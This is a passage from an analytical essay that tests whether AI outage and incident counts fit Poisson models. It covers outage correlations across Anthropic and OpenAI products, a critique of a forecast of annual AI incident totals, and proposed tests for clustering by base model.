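A Poisson process with a changing rate could still produce such ratios. If incidents came every ten days on average in the first half of a record and every two days in the second, the ratio would be 0.51, the same as ChatGPT's. Such growth is plausible because visits to ChatGPT's website rose steeply over the period. A rising rate less easily explains how many gaps were very short. About 35% of Anthropic's gaps and 29% of OpenAI's were shorter than a day, compared with about 17% and 16% for exponential gaps with the same means. The fivefold rise in the example makes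 the share of gaps under a day only a third higher than a constant rate would, while Anthropic's share is about twice as high.

Chu and colleagues also found that OpenAI's monthly counts were significantly correlated up to three months apart, and its weekly counts up to 12 weeks apart. For Anthropic, the limits were one month for monthly counts and seven weeks for weekly counts. Both companies had more incidents on weekdays, so their daily counts followed a weekly cycle.

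Growth alone could explain much of the monthly correlation too. If incidents were independent and their rate rose steadily from 2 to 14 a month over 19 months, neighbouring monthly counts would have an autocorrelation of about 0.5, just above the significance threshold of 0.45. Chu and colleagues did not remove the trend before calculating the autocorrelations, so their results are good evidence against a constant rate but weak evidence against independent increments.

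### Outages that hit several products

The evidence for dependence between one company's products is much stronger. Anthropic's API had an outage on 83% of the days when Claude had one, but on only 6% of all days. The correlation between their daily outage records is 0.88. OpenAI's API had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT had one, compared with 7% of all days.

Chu and colleagues report that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its products, while 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its products. These percentages seem to count each incident once for every product it affected. The Anthropic figure uses a count of 168, but no more than 72 incidents could have affected all three products, because one of them, the Console, had only 72 in total. Counting each incident once gives 56 of 104 for Anthropic, or 54%, and 9 of 335 for OpenAI, or 3%.

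These counts give an observed distribution of batch sizes for the compound Poisson model. Even if faults arrived as a Poisson process, the number of product failures would have a variance-to-mean ratio of 2.6 for Anthropic and 1.6 for OpenAI. However, products may fail together for reasons other than a shared base model. Chu and colleagues suggest that Anthropic isolates its products from one another less well than OpenAI does, and products can also share login systems and servers.

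Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies, but their figures are slightly less clear. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one. ChatGPT had outages on 11% of days overall, so chance would produce about three shared days, and seven or more about 4% of the time. If outages happened only on weekdays, that probability would be about 16%, so the working week may explain all of the excess. Claude and Character.AI both rely on Google's cloud, but they shared no outage days, compared with the two expected by chance.

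Outages at competing companies can still coincide. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) describes a Thursday in September 2026 when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed. The four run on different companies' models, so a shared base model is an unlikely cause. The OECD's monitor recorded the outages as a single event, so its totals would not show that four services failed on the same day.

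### Outages in 2026

Newer data are less conclusive, mainly because the records are short. Anthropic (2026) posted 15 service incidents on its status page from 12 to 26 August 2026, an average of one a day. It first reported four of them on 14 August. The dispersion test gives a D of 20 on 14 degrees of freedom, which a Poisson process would exceed 13% of the time. One of those four incidents had started 18 minutes before midnight on 13 August, and counting it on that day raises the probability to 31%.

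From 3 to 17 November, Anthropic (2026) listed nine incidents, seven of them between the 12th and the 16th. The dispersion test again gives a p-value of 31%. If nine incidents fell at random over 15 days, at least seven would fall within some five-day stretch about one time in ten. Passing the dispersion test is weak evidence for the Poisson model, because with only 15 daily counts the test rejects the model only if the variance-to-mean ratio exceeds 1.7.

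The notices are more informative than the counts, which record each incident below as one entry, however many products or customers it affected. On 24 August, one fault caused errors in Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and other models for almost three hours. On 16 August, a login problem affected five products. The long failure of Claude's Microsoft 365 connector in November came from Microsoft's own service.

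Over the 90 days to 26 August, the government version of Claude had 100% uptime, while claude.ai had 99.36%. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists the government version among the products affected by a fault in February, so the two share at least some models. The government version's better record suggests that many outages come from the systems around a model rather than the model itself. Correlations between outages are therefore a poor substitute for correlations between harmful failures.

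OpenAI's monthly incident counts are fairly steady. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), a commercial tracker of OpenAI's status page, lists 29, 30, 31, 35, 22, 40 and 43 incidents for the months from April to October. D is 9.2 on 6 degrees of freedom, and a constant-rate Poisson process would produce a larger value 16% of the time, but the data are also compatible with a true variance-to-mean ratio as high as 5.6. The share of hours with an open incident varied far more, from 9% in August to 58% in July, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to how long customers went without a working service.

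Other evidence suggests that rates change over longer periods. The network-testing company Ookla counted days when users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI service. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, across four services. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Its disruptions clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models, as one would expect if updates changed the rate. But Claude had almost no user reports in early 2025, so its usual number may be low, and growth in its audience may have inflated the count.

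### A forecast of annual totals

A forecast published in November 2025, with a fuller explanation in January 2026, applies Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database. In its simplest form, such a model is

log μ(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Here μ(t) is the expected number of incidents in year t, b sets the growth rate before 2021, and c changes that rate afterwards. The forecasters added flexible curves, gave recent years more weight and did not allow the predicted total to fall. They assumed incidents occur independently.

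The independence assumption matters little for the central forecast. Poisson regression can estimate the expected total well even when the variance exceeds the mean, provided the trend has the right form. Independence does matter for the range around the forecast, but the forecasters did not rely on it there. They simulated growth with a negative binomial model and allowed for error in the fitted trend.

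They tested the method by predicting each of three years from the years before it. The table adds the range a plain Poisson model would give if its predicted mean were exactly right.

| Year | Predicted | Observed | Plain Poisson 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 75 to 107 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 102 to 138 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 181 to 227 |

The 2023 count of 149 incidents is above the Poisson range. If the true mean had been 120, the chance of 149 or more incidents would have been about 0.6%. This could mean that incidents were linked, but all three predictions were too low, and a simpler explanation is that the rate grew faster than forecast.

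The forecasters widened their 90% range until it contained all three results, after the narrower setting they tried missed 2023. Because they chose the width using these years, the same years cannot independently test it. Even if they had fixed the width in advance, a range that contained the truth only 37% of the time would have covered all three years about once in 20 attempts.

The forecast's ranges were on average 1.68 times as wide as the count they were meant to predict, if "relative width" has its usual meaning. That is almost six times as wide as the plain Poisson ranges and corresponds to a variance more than 30 times the mean. Most of this width presumably reflects uncertainty about growth. The forecast therefore uses a Poisson model for its central estimate but, in effect, not for its range.

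The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple projection of recent growth. This advantage comes entirely from 2024, since the simple projection was closer in both 2022 and 2023.

The median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, and the AI Index has since reported 362. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 302, the probability of 362 or more is about one in 2,300. But the two figures come from different versions of the database. The forecasters counted 215 incidents for 2024, while the AI Index counts 233, and Our World in Data warns that counts for past years continue to change. Scaling the forecast up by the ratio of those 2024 counts gives 327, which raises the probability to about 3%. The forecasters' range was much wider than the Poisson distribution implies and would probably have included 362.

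Their main forecast is a sixfold to elevenfold rise in incidents by 2030, to between 1,250 and 2,500 a year. They calculated the rise from a base of 215 incidents for 2025, but elsewhere they give 215 as the figure for 2024. Measured from their 2025 forecast of 302, the rise would be about fourfold to eightfold.

### Better models and the data they need

Counting faults instead of incidents would remove batches, as long as the analyst also modelled how many incidents each fault causes. But it is hard to know which incidents share a fault. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 severe incidents in systems that run language models under infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. Raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Outsiders seldom have the information to classify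 incidents this way. Chu and colleagues found that only about 6% of public incident reports included a later explanation of the cause.

Without such an explanation, even Anthropic's count of its incidents is ambiguous. On 25 February 2026, it posted three notices within six hours: *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026), *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026), and a third, again about Opus 4.6. These could be three faults or one that returned twice. Three weeks earlier, errors had stopped for 19 minutes and then returned, and Anthropic reported both bursts as one incident in *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026).

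Fitting a separate incident rate for each model version would account for lasting flaws. An analyst would need to know which version was behind each incident and when each deployment used it, and would need enough incidents to compare versions. If two versions are used equally and one causes incidents at twice the rate of the other, the analyst needs about 70 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take nine years at the rate in the self-driving record.

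A negative binomial model needs less information, because it needs only enough periods to estimate how far the variance exceeds the mean. But in its usual form it treats the periods as independent, which makes it unreliable for long forecasts. In the earlier example with rates of 2 or 8 incidents a week, a negative binomial model that matched the weekly variance of 14 would give a 13-week total a standard deviation of 13. The true figure would be 40 if one version stayed in use throughout. A Cox model that keeps the same rate until the next update would correctly give 40, but fitting it requires data from several versions.

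Exposure data, such as miles driven or conversations held, let an analyst distinguish growth in use from growth in danger. The analyst models incidents per unit of use, so the expected count rises with use. Abraham and colleagues did this for 39 self-driving incidents and 23.4 million miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles. The estimated rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. That is a large drop relative to the average, but with so few incidents it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The count also includes some incidents outside California, although the mileage covers only California.

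Proxies for exposure can mislead. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular tools, giving older bookmarks less weight. Between February and September 2025, recorded incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, but the risk adjusted for bookmarks was close to its historical average because bookmarks had also increased. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per use had fallen or bookmarks had grown faster than use.

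### The missing base model

No public dataset of AI incidents appears to record the base model and version behind each entry. The AI Incident Database lists alleged developers and often a product, but a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers many models and versions. California's collision reports include the company but not the general-purpose model, if there is one. Abraham and colleagues used the company names to separate Cruise from Waymo. Anthropic's status page lists model versions, but it covers outages, not harmful answers.

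If base models were recorded, an analyst could test fairly simply whether incidents cluster by model. The analyst would count the pairs of incidents that involve different products but have the same base model and fall in the same week. They would then shuffle the model names among incidents in the same quarter many times, leaving the dates unchanged, and recount the pairs after each shuffle. If the real data had many more pairs than the shuffled data, incidents would be clustering by model. Bursts of press attention or editorial work would affect the real and shuffled data alike, unless they concerned one model.

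Suppose a quarter has 90 incidents, each in a different product, spread evenly over ten base models and at random over 13 weeks. Of the 360 pairs of incidents that share a model, about 28 would also share a week by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. If one flaw put five incidents from the same model into one week, about nine more pairs would share a week. The test would detect that somewhat more than half the time with a single quarter of data. The AI Incident Database already records about 90 incidents a quarter, so the main obstacle is the missing model names.
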